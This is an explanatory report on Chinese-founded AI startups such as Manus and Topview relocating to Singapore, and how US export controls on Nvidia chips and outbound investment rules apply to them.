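# Chinese-Founded AI and Cloud Companies in Singapore and Their Access to Controlled Chips

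## US chip controls and what counts as a Chinese company

In recent years, several AI and cloud companies that began in China have moved their registration or headquarters to Singapore. Many sought foreign customers and investors. Some also need advanced AI chips, which the United States has restricted for Chinese buyers since October 2022. Two companies have drawn most of the attention. Manus, which makes AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little human input), moved its main business from China to Singapore in 2025. Megaspeed, a cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming group, bought billions of dollars of hardware from the American chip designer Nvidia and has since been placed on a US blacklist.

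It can be hard to tell whether a company counts as a Chinese buyer. For example, two engineers might start a company in Beijing, register it in Singapore a few years later, and still be running it when it seeks Nvidia chips. The founders may well say the company isn't Chinese, and its Singapore registration would support that, but US officials may consider other facts. For years, the answer mattered much less if the company only wanted to rent the chips.

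### What the rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports and re-exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. An export is a shipment out of the United States. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another, so sending a server from Singapore to Shenzhen is a re-export. The EAR also cover an "in-country transfer", such as one company handing the same server to another inside Singapore.

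US export controls can govern a sale between two Asian companies because they attach to the goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance on re-exports, an American-made item remains under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) however many times it is resold. A foreign-made item can also fall under the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled US parts or is the direct product of certain US technology or software. The direct-product provision matters a great deal for AI chips because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes. An H200 can go from Taiwan to a warehouse in Singapore without entering the United States and still be subject to US rules.

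Most goods under the EAR need no license for most buyers. Whether one is needed depends first on what the item is. According to a BIS special agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the controls apply to a chip when its "total processing performance" reaches 4,800, or when it reaches 1,600 and the chip's performance per unit of area is high enough. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 all meet this test. They are controlled chips, meaning chips, and servers containing them, that need a US license for some destinations or buyers.

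A controlled chip can require a license because of where it is going, who is buying it, or how it will be used.

In an affidavit supporting a charge against Benlin Yuan, the president of an IT company in Virginia, Fox alleges that a network declared Nvidia processors as goods for customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand, none of whom would have needed a license. Fox alleges that the processors were actually bound for mainland China and Hong Kong, and that some of those bought by a Houston company got there through Singapore and Malaysia. Sending controlled goods to a user or place other than the authorized one is usually called diversion.

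Other controls depend on the buyer's identity. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people who need a license to receive specified US-controlled goods, even if they take delivery in a country with looser restrictions. For AI chips, a headquarters test also treats a buyer as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is registered. The remaining controls, based on end use, can require a license for goods that will go into missiles, chemical weapons or certain supercomputers, even when the country and the customer raise no concern.

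Any one of the three is enough. A Singapore address used to resolve the issue of destination, but never the issue of the buyer's identity. Since November 19, 2026, it no longer resolves the destination issue either, because BIS now requires a license for Singapore itself unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. For the company in the example, the outcome depends on what BIS means by a Chinese buyer.

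### Five facts about one company

The term "Chinese company" combines five facts, which usually all involve the same country but often don't after a company moves abroad. The place of registration is where the company legally exists. The headquarters is where its leaders run it from. Ownership is who holds the shares, traced up to the ultimate parent company. Control is who gives the orders in practice, and a controller may not be listed in the register as an owner or director. The fifth is the location of staff and technology, which covers where the engineers work, where they wrote the code, and where the data and machines are.

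Redomiciling means moving a company's legal home or headquarters to another country, often by putting a new parent company above the old one. Suppose the two engineers own 60% of their Beijing company and a Chinese venture fund owns the rest. They register a holding company in the Cayman Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean that is popular with international investors. The shareholders swap their Beijing shares for Cayman shares in the same proportions. The Cayman company then sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, which signs the contracts with customers and suppliers. Founders can also use a Singapore company as the parent instead of a Cayman one. Lawyers can do all of this while the staff stay in Beijing.

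| Fact | At the start | After the new parent | If the founders and most engineers move too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of the top company | China | Cayman Islands | Cayman Islands |
| Headquarters | Beijing | Singapore on paper, arguably still Beijing | Singapore |
| Ownership | Founders 60%, Chinese fund 40% | The same | The same |
| Control | The founders | The founders | The founders |
| Staff and technology | Beijing | Beijing | Mostly Singapore, with technology that began in Beijing |

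Moving to Singapore does not by itself change who owns or controls a company. That happens only if an owner sells or whoever controls the company steps back. No later transaction can change where the company's technology came from.

Analysts use the critical term "Singapore-washing" for such moves. *The 'Singapore-washing' strategy starts to unwind* (Ang, 2026) describes well-known companies that differ in which of the five facts tie them to China. The fashion retailer Shein moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2021 but still relies on nearly 10,000 suppliers in the Chinese province of Guangdong. TikTok built up a Singapore headquarters under a Singaporean chief executive, but US officials still treated it as Chinese because the Chinese company ByteDance owned it. Manus went furthest and closed almost all its operations in China. Xin Sun of King's College London told Ang that the strategy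 is credible only for companies that cut their operational ties completely, and gave Manus as the example. Seven weeks later Beijing ordered Meta, the American company that had bought Manus, to undo the purchase, so cutting ties may persuade a Western customer without persuading the Chinese government.

Governments consider different facts when deciding whether a company is Chinese. Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge*, argues that control of an AI firm depends on who controls its technical core rather than who owns its shares, and that much of the firm's value lies in what its founders and engineers know. Kam interprets Beijing's interest in Manus in the same way, saying that officials wanted to know where the early research took place and who built the product. Kam proposes a broader checklist for Southeast Asian governments, covering who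 finances a firm and can direct it, whether founders or investors keep a veto or informal influence, and how the firm gets its chips and cloud services.

US chip rules have relied mainly on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and less on who owns their shares. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by companies on the list, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the change suspended until January 10, 2027. Even in force, the rule would apply only to companies whose owners are on the list, and ordinary Chinese venture funds are not.

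Where the company in the example is registered does not determine whether it counts as Chinese. If the founders run it from Beijing, registration in the Cayman Islands probably does not help them, because the headquarters is still in China. If they have really moved to Singapore and the company has no Chinese parent, the headquarters test does not seem to cover it, even if every shareholder is a Chinese citizen. What counts as really moving is very much open to argument, and a seller with a large order has little incentive to challenge the company's claim that it has moved.

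### Buying chips, renting them, or using someone else's model

A company that needs computing power can get it in three ways, which US law has treated very unequally. It can buy chips and put them in a data center. It can rent chips, often from a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips in data centers. Or it can send questions to a finished American AI model through the developer's interface.

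BIS wrote its rules for purchases, in which hardware is shipped, someone files a declaration, and officials can in principle inspect the machine afterwards.

A customer that rents chips can use them over a network from anywhere, while the chips stay in a data center in, say, Malaysia. For years, the law on this rested on a letter. A company asked in October 2008 whether cloud computing fell under the EAR, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that providing computing capacity did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter of whatever the customer computed, since the customer got the main benefit. There were exceptions for software or manuals that themselves fell under the EAR, and for providers who knew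 that their service would help with missiles in certain countries or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

The reasoning was sensible for the service BIS was considering. The company had explained that jobs moved around a pool of machines and that nobody could tell which customer was using which system. BIS relied on this when it decided that one set of limits on access by foreign nationals was impractical for the cloud. By contrast, a customer who rents several thousand particular Nvidia chips for a year to train a model is close to owning them for the length of the contract. But the principle was that no goods had moved, and that remained true at any scale. By the time of a third opinion in 2014, DeButts (2014) could tell cloud providers that the guidance was complete and that they could legally serve customers abroad without needing export authorization.

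Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could often rent one, even without a Singapore registration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then closed much of this gap with a rule on data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with the existing controls on physical shipment.

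Using a model through its interface is even further from an export, because the chips and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) stay where they are. The closest official opinion is from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014), which considered customers who use cloud software without downloading it. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule that included a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but it never enforced the rule. The control would have applied to someone who sent the model abroad, but hardly to someone who asked it questions. In practice, model developers have set most of the limits on this kind of access by deciding which countries and companies they will serve. For a startup whose product runs on an American model, those terms can matter more than all the chip rules.

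### From the first controls to the H200 decision

The main dates up to the end of 2025 are few.

- October 7, 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, including Hong Kong. The stated purpose is to limit China's access to computing for military modernization and surveillance.
- October 25, 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widens the restrictions. They now take in chips that Nvidia had designed for China after the first rule.
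- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a licensing system for chips that covers the whole world in tiers, along with the control on model weights.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates its formal repeal, for the most part, to November 2026.
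- December 8, 2025: President Donald Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China.

The December decision reversed three years of policy for one fairly powerful chip, the H200. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) gave the terms as a 25% surcharge and shipments to "approved customers" only. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it was holding Yuan and another man over an alleged scheme to smuggle H100s and H200s to China, according to Axios' *DOJ*. A Houston businessman had already pleaded guilty in October in a case involving at least $160 million worth of the same chips.

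The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into force on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the "presumption of denial", under which an applicant should expect a refusal, with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200. Under the new policy, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States, and American orders come first. An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, so this part of the rules already addressed remote access. Washington collects the 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China.

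Nvidia sold few H200s to China at first, even after the US permitted the sales. In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, described exports as a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Deliveries to ByteDance and the internet group Tencent began in August. Each company's US license was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

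Trade then picked up and stopped again. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason, but the most likely one is that Beijing has restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne cites reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China would not approve large-scale imports. US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had presumably already cleared the American controls.

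Even at its most open, the policy did not ease access for Chinese companies abroad. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for re-exports and for any buyer outside China that is headquartered in China or has a parent company headquartered there. A company in Shenzhen could therefore apply for H200s with some hope of success, while its Singapore subsidiary should have expected a refusal for the same chips. If US officials do not accept that a company has moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, it is worse placed to get these chips in Singapore than in China.

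## Tabcut and the startups that moved in 2024

Tabcut is a small company that sells software to merchants on TikTok, including an AI-generated presenter for live streams and tools for analyzing and making short videos. Wu Cunsong and Chen Binghui founded it in Hangzhou, China, in June 2022. In March 2024 they moved its global headquarters to Singapore, a move that had little obvious connection with chips.

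Wu told Bloomberg that he moved to be in "a place abundant with capital for financing". He said Chinese venture firms had demanded financial and operating details for months before making a decision. The Edge Singapore ran the June 2024 report as *China’s AI start-ups head to S'pore in bid for global growth*. Tabcut had raised $5.6 million in late 2023 from Kamet Capital, a Singapore firm that manages the wealth of rich families. This was a few months before Tabcut moved its headquarters, and the investor may well have influenced the choice of city.

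### From Tabcut to Topview

Tabcut's video tool seems to have become a separate company, Topview AI. This is an inference, because Kamet's announcement of its investment in Topview does not mention Tabcut, but the evidence is strong. At an event in Hangzhou in January 2025, Tabcut's head of data presented Topview's products and said they were trained on Tabcut's store of videos, according to Momentum Works' *What Rocket Internet and Prosus can teach Chinese companies expanding globally*. Topview's founders, who go by Jensen Wu and Albert Chen, have the same surnames as Tabcut's founders. Kamet Capital (2025) also says it lent Topview office space in its early days and helped it set up its headquarters in Singapore. The conflicting founding dates are consistent with this link too. The directory of IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives 2022, while the investment database in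 Preqin's *TopView PTE. LTD* gives 2024. The earlier date presumably refers to the start in Hangzhou and the later one to the Singapore company.

Kamet invested $8.5 million in the business in August 2025, at a valuation of about $30.7 million according to TechNode Global, and Preqin lists another $5.5 million in February 2026. By October 2026, Topview had five million registered users and was moving from marketing clips into tools for short films, according to the company release *Singapore-headquartered Topview AI expands filmmaking tools* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026).

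The company kept an office in Hangzhou. In an interview from around early 2025, Momentum Works' *How AI humans are killing marketing*, Jensen Wu praised the city's transparent subsidies and its supply of graduates from Zhejiang University. One of the two interviewers, who runs the consulting firm Momentum Works, said the firm regularly took clients to see Wu's office there. The other called Singapore the company's first overseas expansion, which is a smaller step than moving its headquarters. Wu had spent 13 years at the Chinese internet group Alibaba, and Topview sells its software through Alibaba's online marketplace, as Alibaba Cloud's *AI Video Solution* shows.

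Tabcut moved its headquarters and fundraising but kept an office in China, probably with engineers in it. Its market hardly had to change, because TikTok does not operate in mainland China and Tabcut's product was for selling abroad from the start. If Topview had ordered controlled chips, the seller would have had to decide whether a company with its chief executive's office in Hangzhou was really headquartered in Singapore.

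### Wiz and Climind

Two other companies in the 2024 report made different moves. Jianfeng Lu left the Chinese city of Nanjing and set up Wiz Holdings, now known as WIZ.AI, in Singapore in 2019. Because the company started in Singapore, it didn't have to redomicile. Lu's team built a speech recognition system and sold customer-service bots in Latin America, Southeast Asia and northern Africa, but he chose not to sell in China. His early backers included Hillhouse Capital and the American fund Tiger Global. WIZ.AI's *Voice agent pioneer WIZ.AI raises tens of millions in Series B* announced a later round led by a Japanese bank's venture fund and joined by a Thai bank's venture arm. The Edge Singapore's report doesn't specify where Wiz's engineers work, but of the three companies, Wiz has the weakest visible ties to China.

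Climind, a ten-person company founded in Hong Kong in 2023, made AI tools for professionals who work on environmental and social reporting. In June 2024 it was preparing to move to Singapore within weeks, and its chief technology officer, Qian Yiming, already lived there. Qian mentioned state funding and political stability. Karen Wong, the chief executive, said that Singapore made sense for branding and public relations as well as for compliance.

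Some leading American AI tools are unavailable in Hong Kong, whereas US and Chinese firms can compete side by side in Singapore, according to The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* (2026). This also makes Hong Kong less practical for anyone building on large language models.

### Capital, customers, rules and chips

Capital is the best-supported motive for Tabcut's move, since Wu gave it himself and the company did raise money. It may be a weaker reason for founders deciding now. Singapore Law Watch, citing figures from EY-Parthenon and a government agency, reports that venture funding in Singapore fell 34% in 2025, to $4.6 billion, and the number of deals fell from 725 to 472. Chinese founders' views had also shifted by July 2026, when more of them saw better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley, according to CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese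 AI stars* (2026), though that comparison doesn't include Singapore.

Access to foreign customers is a close second among the reasons for moving. Wiz never wanted Chinese customers. Jensen Wu attributed the choice of Singapore to its Western-style legal processes and corporate governance and its close links to China. A cautious European buyer would presumably sign a Singapore contract more readily than a Hangzhou one.

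Chinese regulation is harder to assess. Since 2023 Beijing has asked companies to register their algorithms before they launch consumer AI services. A founder of Linkloud, a consulting firm for Chinese AI entrepreneurs, told Bloomberg that developers in China could not engage in "free explorations". Such limits are a serious constraint on a company building a chatbot for the Chinese public, but much less of one on a company that makes sales videos for TikTok, wherever its office is.

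The Edge Singapore's report calls access to chips "equally crucial" and notes that Tabcut could buy Nvidia's latest products in Singapore. But that is the reporter's assessment, and Wu's quoted remarks are about funding. The report does not document Tabcut, Wiz or Climind buying or renting controlled chips, and neither do Topview's later announcements. Wiz settled in Singapore three years before the first chip controls, so the controls cannot have been its original reason for settling there.

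A company like Topview also probably did not need to own such chips. Jensen Wu said that a month of OpenAI's services might have cost the company $10,000 in 2024 and would cost only $1,000 by the time of the interview. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip, $10,000 pays for five or six H100s running all month. Wu had recently switched to Google's Gemini and thought he might switch back. He compared large models to cloud computing, a utility where the choice of supplier does not determine whether a business succeeds.

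That bill leaves out part of the computing. Topview trained its digital presenters on Tabcut's videos, and by October 2026 its users were generating about a million videos a day. Some of that work runs on other companies' models. Topview AI's *Seedance 2.0 Masterclass*, an event for filmmakers in California, taught them to use a ByteDance video model inside Topview, so at least some of the heavy computation probably runs on machines that Topview neither owns nor chooses. Topview's funding sets a rough limit on the rest. If it had spent the whole $13.9 million of its Series A, the funding round that included both recent investments, on H100s at an assumed $40,000 each with their servers, it would own about 350, a small purchase compared with Megaspeed's, which ran to billions of dollars.

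The move made even less difference to renting, since Tabcut could have rented chips abroad while still based in Hangzhou. In July 2025 the headquarters test still applied to buyers in Singapore, although zhangxinyue (2025), in the technology outlet TMTPost, lists the absence of US chip restrictions among Singapore's attractions.

Access to American models is a more plausible technical motive than access to chips. OpenAI was tightening its limits on access from China in mid-2024, as these companies were moving, and Topview's product depended on OpenAI at the time. Wu did not give this as a reason, but losing a model supplier would cause a startup problems within a day, whereas a startup that cannot buy H100s can usually rent computing power.

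### How many companies have moved

Singapore does not publish figures on startups by country of origin, and in December 2025 Reuters found no official count of relocated Chinese AI companies. Bloomberg wrote of "scores" in 2024 but did not list them. The other available numbers, given below, measure related things. The first three come from The Edge Singapore's report and the last from Faridi (2026), in *Singapore Emerges As Asia’s AI Hub As Anthropic And Mistral Expand Operations*.

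| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 1,100 | AI startups of every origin in Singapore at the end of 2023 |
| 70% to 80% | Share of Chinese software and AI startups that target customers worldwide, as estimated by the Linkloud founder |
| 425 | Members of a chat group that Lu runs for Chinese entrepreneurs who want to relocate, not all of them in AI |
| More than 40 | AI companies of every origin that opened or expanded offices in Singapore in 2026 |

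Lu's chat group comes closest to a measure of how many startups moved, but its members are people who would like to move. The Linkloud estimate is easy to misread as a count of companies that moved, because a company can sell worldwide while based in Hangzhou.

Counting Singapore registrations would not show how many companies really relocated either. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi chatbot, contracts with its users through Moonshot AI PTE. LTD., a company registered in Singapore, according to its *Terms of Service* (2026). Yet Moonshot was only starting to hire for a sales role in the city in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows* (2026). A register would list a Singapore company, although Moonshot was in practice a Chinese company with a foreign subsidiary. "Dozens, perhaps more" is probably a fair guess at the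 number of real relocations.

### The dispute over "Singapore-washing"

Critics who use the term "Singapore-washing" charge that these companies change their address to escape scrutiny from foreign customers and regulators. Topview's publicity gives this charge some support. Kamet Capital's announcement says the company launched in Singapore in 2024 and its founders had careers at "one of Asia's top 5 tech giants", but mentions neither Alibaba nor Hangzhou. The October 2026 release also leaves out China. However, Jensen Wu talked freely about Alibaba and Hangzhou on a business podcast, so the company seems to be playing down its Chinese origins rather than hiding them.

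One argument in the startups' defense is that companies with no Chinese past to obscure also choose Singapore. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, lists new laboratories from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects data from websites, runs its Asia-Pacific business from the city even though 60% of its Asian customers come from China and India. Its chief revenue officer, Gunja Gargeshwari, told Ang that every AI company he works with from China, Korea or Japan uses Singapore as a hub.

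This shows that Singapore has ordinary commercial attractions, but it doesn't quite answer the charge. OpenAI opened a branch and remains an American company, whereas a startup that relocates its headquarters is asking to be seen differently. For Tabcut, the commercial explanation still looks stronger, and the critics' term fits its later publicity better than its reasons for moving. It had a Singapore investor before it had a Singapore headquarters, it already sold a product for use abroad, and there is no sign that the move allowed it to buy chips it couldn't have bought otherwise.

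### What Singapore gains and risks

Singapore competes for these companies. *AI 升级为新加坡国家战略核心* ("AI becomes the core of Singapore's national strategy"), a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun (Yu and Wen, 2026), presents the government's 2026 budget as an opportunity for Chinese AI firms to set up international or regional headquarters. It lists tax deductions of up to 400% on qualifying AI spending, grants covering up to 70% of the cost of expanding abroad, and a five-year work pass for AI specialists with no quota. Singapore has also supported Topview by admitting the company to an IMDA startup program and its chief executive to a scheme for experienced founders.

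The return to Singapore can be substantial. Headquarters and professional services made up 62.5% of the business spending that investors of all nationalities committed to Singapore across all industries in 2025, according to *Is Singapore still South-east Asia's headquarters haven?* (Leow, 2026). Singapore also gains jobs, partly because of Chinese travel restrictions. Gargeshwari said that researchers at some of his Chinese customers cannot leave China without telling the government, so those companies need local staff in Singapore.

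Kam, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, weighs these gains against the risk that companies there could become "unwitting conduits" through which Chinese firms reach restricted American chips, cloud services, models or data. For a company of Topview's size, the risk involving chips seems slight, and access to models is the more realistic concern. Washington can limit that access without singling out Chinese firms. Ang reported in June 2026 that the US government had barred people outside the United States from using Anthropic's powerful Mythos model, a restriction that would also apply to Singaporeans.

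Kam's proposed checklist also applies to companies without Chinese founders, and Kam wants governments to welcome firms that do research locally and train local people. It is hard to tell from outside whether Topview does either. Its announcements cover users, videos and investment, but not how many of its engineers work in Singapore and how many are still in Hangzhou.

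## Manus moves from Beijing to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that can screen résumés, analyze stocks or build a simple website from a short instruction. A startup called Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025, and Chinese state media soon called it the next DeepSeek, after the Chinese lab whose models had caused some American technology shares to fall earlier that year. Within four months the company had taken American investment, moved its headquarters to Singapore and begun laying off most of its staff in China. It left much less behind in China than Tabcut, which kept an office in Hangzhou after its move.

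The chief executive, Xiao Hong, built apps for the Chinese messaging platform WeChat before founding Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Its first product was Monica, a browser extension that summarizes videos and documents. Xiao's co-founders at Manus were Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, and Zhang Tao, who ran product.

### The companies behind Manus

Much of the legal part of the move had happened two years earlier. Corporate records cited by The Wire China (2026) show that the founders set up a Singapore company in 2023, wholly owned by a Cayman Islands company. When Manus launched, its privacy policy already named the Singapore company as the provider.

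| Company | Registered | At the launch, March 2025 | At the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly Effect Holding | Cayman Islands | Parent of the Singapore company | The same, unless Meta's purchase changed it |
| Butterfly Effect Pte | Singapore, August 2023 | Provider of Manus on paper, with a secretarial firm's address | Headquarters and operating company |
| Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology | Beijing, April 2022 | Developer and main employer | Still registered, with its offices empty |

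Another branch ran from the Cayman Islands through a Hong Kong company to a second Beijing company, Beijing Red Butterfly Technology, according to zhangxinyue and ChainCatcher. Xiao himself held shares in the original Beijing company, so the Cayman parent cannot have owned all of it. In such cases, Chinese startups with foreign investors often use contracts that give a subsidiary control of the older company. Red Butterfly may have been that subsidiary, but this is a guess based on the ownership structure.

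According to the scholar Marina Zhang (2026), a structure made up of a Cayman company and a Singapore company replaced one centered on Beijing in mid-2025. Both companies already existed, so the restructuring probably shifted work and day-to-day control within an existing chain of companies.

### Benchmark's $75 million and the Treasury inquiry

In April 2025 the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Butterfly Effect at about $500 million. By May 9 the US Treasury had asked Benchmark whether new limits on American investment abroad covered the deal, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025).

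These limits, the Outbound Investment Security Program, took effect on January 2, 2025. They apply to American money going into Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology or AI. Treasury's reasoning, set out in U.S. Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2024), is that American investors also bring contacts, management help and prestige. Treasury does not screen deals in advance. The investor has to work out whether the company counts as Chinese and whether its work is on the list. For AI, the main categories are these:

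- **Banned:** investing in a Chinese company that develops AI meant for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or AI trained with more than 10^25 computational operations (10^24 if it learned mainly from biological sequences).
- **Allowed, but the investor must notify Treasury within 30 days of closing:** investing in a Chinese company that develops AI intended for uses such as cybersecurity or controlling robots, or AI trained with more than 10^23 operations.

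Benchmark's lawyers had advised that the rules didn't apply, partly because they did not consider Manus to be based in China. Its parent was a Cayman company, and its employees worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China.

This looks weak under the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024). The rule counts a company as Chinese if it is registered in China, has its headquarters there, or has its principal place of business there, meaning the place from which managers direct it. The founders reportedly moved to Singapore only in May, after the investment. The rule can also cover a foreign parent that incurs more than half its operating expenses through Chinese companies doing work the rule lists, even if the parent controls them by contract.

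A company also counts as Chinese if Chinese persons hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power. Chinese citizens living abroad count as Chinese persons unless they are also US citizens or US permanent residents. All of Manus's founders were Chinese citizens, according to Singapore registry documents. A $75 million investment at a $500 million valuation buys roughly 13% to 15% of a company, depending on whether the valuation includes the new money. The rest stayed with the founders, earlier investors and any staff who held shares. Chinese persons quite likely held at least half, and moving to Singapore would not have changed that.

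The lawyers had a better argument in calling Manus a "wrapper", a product built around other companies' models. Treasury's definition of an AI system includes such products, but a company "develops" one only if it does something like designing or substantively modifying the underlying model. Building an agent around Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, would not seem to count.

Manus had also fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models, which means training them further on its own examples. The rule excuses fine-tuning only for internal, non-commercial use, and Manus was a commercial product. The remaining issue is scale. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on. For an illustrative model with 7 billion weights:

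- Original training on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^23 operations.
- Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^19.

The first figure is above the notification threshold, while the second is less than one two-thousandth of it. Whether Benchmark had to notify Treasury would therefore depend on whether Treasury counted Alibaba's training as well as Manus's. Even if it did, Benchmark's likely offense would have been failing to notify. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $368,136 or twice the transaction's value, so Benchmark would have faced at most $150 million if it had supplied the whole sum.

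No outcome of the inquiry seems to be public. In a late 2025 letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2025) complained that Treasury had published nothing from its program review, which was due by April 1.

Congress has since put the program into law through the COINS Act of December 2025. Treasury has until March 13, 2027 to write new rules, and the existing ones apply until then, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The act adds a looser test of whether a company is under a country's "direction or control". Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) expects this test to cover more companies with minority Chinese ownership. However, Mondaq's *US Law Will Widen Constraints on Outbound Investments* notes that the new definition does not expressly include individuals, so the treatment of founders who are Chinese citizens may depend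 on Treasury's new rules.

### The cuts in China

After the Benchmark deal, the company's leaders discussed setting up a headquarters outside China and completely separating the global and Chinese businesses, The Information reported in *Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal*. In June the Singapore company changed its address from its secretarial firm's to a WeWork office. On June 18 Zhang Tao told a conference in Singapore that the company was now headquartered there.

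The layoffs came to light on July 8. According to zhangxinyue, the company had about 120 people in China, had moved more than 40 core technical staff to Singapore and was offering the rest severance. City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (2025) cites that report for its figures, and Marina Zhang gives the same split. On these numbers, about 80 people lost their jobs.

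Some accounts reverse the figure and say 40 people stayed in China, which is probably wrong. The confusion may come from reports, summarized in The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*, that several dozen employees were still there shortly before the company closed the whole China team. Many of those employees soon left. Yicai Global's *Developer of Viral AI Agent Manus Restructures Teams, Cites Efficiency Push* reports that the company confirmed only a restructuring to improve efficiency and gave no numbers.

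By August the China offices were empty. In December Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and Silicon Valley, so the staff who had moved from China made up at most about two-fifths of the company.

Manus also withdrew from the Chinese market. In March it had announced a Chinese version that would run entirely on Qwen models and Chinese computing platforms. San Yan Pro (2025) reported in *Manus cleared Weibo, official website shows 'unavailable in your area'* that by July Manus had dropped that plan, its Chinese social media accounts were blank, and its website showed visitors from China a notice that Manus was unavailable in their region.

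Cui Fan, a professor who advises China's commerce ministry, wrote that US investment restrictions had "undoubtedly" driven this step-by-step withdrawal. The Internet Governance Project takes the same view. The sequence of events is consistent with this, but the US rule depends on what the investor knew on the day it invested, so a move in June could not change whether the April deal complied. The move was more useful for the next deal, Meta's purchase at the end of the year. The rules exempt an American buyer that buys out all the Chinese ownership, and that exemption might have covered the purchase.

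Manus also had a commercial reason to move. Xiao said on a podcast that foreign users might be willing to pay five times as much for software as Chinese users, and in dollars.

### Did Manus need chips?

The evidence that chips drove the move is weak. zhangxinyue quotes a source close to the company who said it could not get Nvidia's best chips, which had slowed its work. zhangxinyue also cites reports in Singapore that the research lead named US export restrictions as a critical factor. Lin's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* calls chip access "a major factor" and points to US restrictions of April 2025 on chips including the A100 and H100. But the US had restricted the A100 and H100 since October 2022. The April 2025 restrictions applied to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling to China.

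Manus denied that chips had anything to do with the move, saying it did not develop large language models and so did not need advanced Nvidia chips, according to Malay Mail. The company had an obvious interest in saying so while Treasury was asking questions, but the denial is consistent with what is known about how its product worked.

According to *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), the Manus team could start by either training its own agent model from open-source ones or building on the best models available. Ji had trained models from scratch at his previous startup, but GPT-3 made them irrelevant overnight. This time he chose to build on other companies' models, partly because the team could then ship improvements in hours instead of weeks.

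In Manus, a model reads the task and chooses an action, such as opening a web page. The software carries out the action in a virtual machine, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model to choose the next action. A typical task takes about 50 actions. The model therefore takes in roughly a hundred tokens for every one it generates, so the price of input matters a great deal. Ji gives the example of Claude Sonnet, for which Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens, or 30 cents if its servers still held them from an earlier step.

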